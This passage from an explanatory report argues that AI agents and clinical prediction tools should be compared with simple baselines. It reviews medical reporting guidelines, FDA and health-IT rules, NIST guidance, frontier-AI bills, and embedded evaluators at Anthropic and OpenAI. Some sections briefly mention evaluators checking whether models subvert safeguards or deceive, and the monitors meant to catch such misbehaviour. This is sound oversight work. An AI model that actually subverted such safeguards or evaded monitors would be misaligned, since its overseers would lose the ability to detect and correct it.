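Customers may also learn to exploit the agent. If word spreads that ticking the box for a faulty item sends a request to the agent, and that the agent accepts most claims, the share of unusual requests will rise and the agent's accuracy on them will fall below 80%. The trial should therefore run for several months, and auditors should grade requests from the last month separately. In a live trial, customers in the other groups will hear the same rumour and tick the box too, but this won't affect the outcome where the rule alone decides.

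## What developers, buyers and regulators can require

The retailer had to run these tests itself, because nothing obliged the vendor to compare its agent with a rule or to test it at a shop the vendor hadn't chosen. Most rules and guidance for clinical software and AI agents leave the same gap. Some call for an outside test, but very few call for a comparison with a simpler method.

### Rules for clinical prediction tools

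Medical researchers and journals use three guidelines for AI prediction tools. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of what a paper about a prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether such a study is biased. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers reports of small, early studies in which staff use a tool on real patients. None requires comparing the tool with a baseline or testing it on outside data. A team that tested its model on a random half of its own patients, without comparing it with anything, can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by reporting this clearly.

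The guidelines can still expose other faults. PROBAST reviewers check whether every input would be available when the prediction is needed. That check should have raised doubts about Epic's first sepsis alert, which used antibiotic orders as an input. A DECIDE-AI report on Penda's assistant would have had to describe how clinicians used it, including the notes they typed after the patient had left.

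The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that meets all four is exempt from the FDA's requirements both before and after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The FDA therefore doesn't require a baseline comparison or an outside test for these tools.

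Being able to review a recommendation is a poor substitute for either. Even reading the full formula of Epic's first sepsis alert wouldn't have told a hospital how well the alert would rank its patients.

The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026, replacing a 2022 version that critics had accused of holding back new software. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the new version and a companion document allow more products to be sold without FDA review. The agency didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes this large. The day after it released the new version, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

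Software that still counts as a device gets more scrutiny. But most new devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is different from showing that they beat a simple baseline. A new early warning score could match an older commercial one and still do no better than the free NEWS score.

A separate US rule covers predictive tools that come with certified health records software, as Epic's alert did. The federal office for health information technology issued it in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Developers must give users detailed facts about each tool. The office calls these "model card" requirements, according to Covington's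 *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The card has a place for external validation, where a developer can state that it has no such information, but no place for a simpler method's score.

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), from the same office under a newer name, proposed removing the card requirement and opened the proposal for public comment. Holland & Knight (2026) says the removal would take effect on the day the office publishes a final rule. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a fair complaint about a card that gives an AUC of 0.80 with no comparison, since a hospital can't tell from it whether the tool is worth having. It is also a reason to add the score of a free method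 on the same patients to the card.

### Guidance for AI agents and the bills before Congress

Guidance on AI agents comes closer to requiring a baseline, but it is voluntary. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes reporting how trivial agents and human experts score on a benchmark. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST advises organisations to compare a system's expected benefits and costs with appropriate benchmarks, consider alternatives without AI, and document how far results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. A company that took this seriously would do most of what the retailer did. But the framework covers every kind of AI and doesn't specify which baselines to run, so a less serious company could satisfy it with written assurances instead of a test.

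AI companies' own reports usually compare a new model with earlier or rival models, and also describe tests by outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and long tasks done without supervision, and included METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Although this measure uses human completion times, it doesn't show whether a person or a script would do the same job better or more cheaply.

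Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody yet has a settled way to measure. Claims about usefulness should be easier to standardise, because an employer can often say which pieces of work it would accept.

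Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would regulate the most advanced models, though none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Another, the FRONTIER Act, included model cards, independent audits and ongoing assessments when it was introduced in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

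The bills therefore address testing by someone other than the developer. They focus on danger, though, and none of the provisions in these two accounts would require a developer to show that its agent beats a simpler method. A regulator may still need a baseline to assess danger. If a model explains how to make a poison, the danger it adds depends on what the same person could have found with a search engine. Uplift studies measure that added danger.

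| Rule or guidance | Baseline | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI, DECIDE-AI | Not required | Not required |
| FDA, software that isn't a device | Not required | Not required |
| FDA, most new devices | A similar device already on sale | Depends on the device |
| US rule for health records software | Not required | Developer must disclose any results it has |
| Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Recommended | Only safeguards against leaked tasks |
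| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended in general terms |
| Three frontier-AI bills | No known provision | Outside evaluation of dangers |

### Who can look inside the AI companies

Some outsiders already have access, and more should have it soon. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

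Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

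These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review, although the company redacted nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

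METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is an example of this control, because most of its key evidence is redacted. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. The report's baseline is Anthropic's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

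OpenAI agreed terms with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in detail.

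| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors that should catch it | Its findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
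| Transluce, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A report on released models only, with redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

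Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

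None of the published plans includes comparing an agent with a simpler method, because the assessors are looking for danger rather than usefulness. But a baseline would make some of their results easier to interpret. Suppose METR found that one of OpenAI's monitors caught 90% of planted misbehaviour. That would be impressive if a plain search for suspicious commands caught 30%, but much less so if the search caught 88%.

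A buyer needs far less access than these assessors do. The retailer can compare a released agent with a rule using only the agent's answers to requests that the retailer's auditors have graded.

### A one-page statement for a claimed gain

Anyone who claims that an agent is better than an alternative should be able to support the claim on one page. The table shows two versions of that page for the refund agent, the first based on the vendor's advertisement and the second on the retailer's tests. The costs, repeat runs, release number and retest date did not appear earlier in the example.

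| | Vendor's advertisement | Retailer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide refund requests | Approve or refuse each request under the written policy |
| Outcome | "Correct" decisions, with no definition | Same decision as the auditors, who didn't see the agent's answer, with a reply on time |
| Baselines and their tuning | None | Approve everything: 85%. Two-condition rule from an experienced clerk, who saw no test requests: 91%. Clerks: 93% |
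| Cost per request | Not stated | Agent: 30 cents. Rule: under 1 cent |
| Repeats | Not stated | One run for the main score. On 200 requests run five times, the agent gave the same decision every time for 180 |
| Result and 95% interval | 92%, no interval | 88%, which is 3.0 points below the rule (1.0 to 5.0 below) |
| Sites | Existing clients, not named | This retailer. At a second one, 2.0 points below a refitted rule (4.1 below to 0.1 above) |
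| Version tested | Not stated | Release 3.2, with the model and settings on file |
| Date of retest | None | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or scaffold |
| Who ran it | The vendor | The retailer, with no payment from the vendor |

The vendor's 92% could be true, but its column gives a buyer almost nothing to check. The retailer's column is also incomplete because it has no score for a single call to the same model. Without that score, readers can't tell whether the agent's scaffold helps, though the vendor's engineers need it more than the retailer does.

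The retailer could fill in the same page for the combined system, in which the agent decides only the unusual requests. That system was right 94% of the time and would cost about 5 cents per request. The retailer would have to state whether it defined "unusual" before it saw the results. The page would also show that the system beat the clerks by only one percentage point, so the case for replacing them would rest mostly on cost.

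Buyers can require this page without a new law by making it a condition of the contract. The contract should also let them run other methods on the same cases and publish the results, and should require the vendor to announce new versions in advance. Developers can require the page from their own engineers before releasing a more elaborate scaffold, with a minimal agent as the baseline. A regulator could add it to the model card for health software, or require it whenever a company advertises an accuracy figure for an agent. The page's last line should state who paid for the test and who could change the report. Transluce plans to document such conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a vendor could do the same.

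### Objections to mandatory comparison

#### Cost

Grading is most of the cost of the retailer's test. Two auditors who each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 requests, at $30 an hour, cost about $5,000. Running the agent costs $300 and running the rule costs almost nothing, so a company that has paid for a proper test of the agent can add a simple baseline for very little. A retailer with 50,000 requests a year would spend $15,000 a year on the agent, so a $5,300 test is a sensible precaution.

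A shop with 2,000 requests a year would spend only $600 on the agent, and the same test would cost nearly nine times that. Small buyers shouldn't each have to run one. They could share a test with similar shops, or rely on a larger company's page and check a few dozen of their own requests. Cost is also a serious objection for long tasks. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, called assessing a complete agent expensive. Comparing one with skilled people costs even more. For such tasks, it would be reasonable to require one cheap baseline but not every plausible one.

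#### Gaming by choice of baseline

A vendor that must name a baseline will be tempted to pick a weak one, such as MEWS instead of NEWS. The best protection is to have someone else choose it. A buyer can name the baseline in the contract, and a medical society could name one for each kind of clinical tool. The page should also record who tuned the baseline and for how long.

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Once developers know the official baseline, they can aim to beat that one method on its usual test cases, and the baseline may stay in place after a better simple method appears. A vendor's rival, by contrast, wants a baseline that is hard to beat and may spend months perfecting a supposedly simple rule. Even so, specialists can challenge a named baseline, for example by objecting that a vendor used MEWS when NEWS was available, which they can't do when an advertisement names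 no baseline.

#### Trade secrets

Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding that information, but they don't justify withholding the page, which contains no model weights, training data or source code. The retailer can produce the page without the vendor's help.

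The objection is stronger when the evidence comes from inside the company. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will have to trust a committee that sees the full report. Test cases also need some secrecy, because developers could train on published ones. A tester can keep the cases private and publish how it chose and graded them, but then outsiders can't add their own baseline unless the tester agrees to run it.

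#### Delay to useful tools

Requiring proof before use can do harm. MetroHealth's patients did better when doctors saw Epic's first sepsis alert, but MetroHealth might never have used the alert if hospitals had first needed evidence that it ranked patients well. FDA Commissioner Makary made a broader version of this argument when he said the January 2026 guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

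Requiring a comparison doesn't have to delay use of the tool. MetroHealth used its alert for about half the patients in the trial that tested it. Once auditors have graded a set of old cases, running an agent and a rule on them can take only days. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, a buyer could start using the tool at once and require the vendor to supply the comparison page within six months.

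The objection is valid for rules that demand too much evidence. Even the trial in Nairobi's clinics was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients, so requiring proof of that benefit for every tool would in effect ban many helpful ones. A regulator could instead ask for a comparison of diagnoses and treatment plans, and require proof of better health only for tools that act without a clinician's check.

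#### Models that change faster than trials finish

GPT-4o was already an old model by the time the results of the Nairobi trial came out. A company could reasonably ask why it should pay for a trial of a version it will have replaced before the results arrive.

However, the retailer can reuse the graded requests and the rule's answers when the vendor releases a new version, so repeating the comparison costs only the $300 needed to run the agent. A quick check on 200 requests costs $60. The retailer should keep some requests that the vendor's systems have never processed, in case the old ones end up in a model's training data.

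Results from a trial in real use are harder to apply to a new version of the agent. The new version may explain its refusals differently or make clerks trust it more, and rerunning old requests won't detect either change. Buyers then have to decide how similar the new version is to the one in the trial. If the underlying model has changed a lot, another trial may be the only good way to know.

Because agents change quickly, a bad result also goes out of date. The retailer's page shows that release 3.2 lost to the rule, but that is weak evidence about a release that comes out a year later, so the retest date protects the vendor as well as the buyer.
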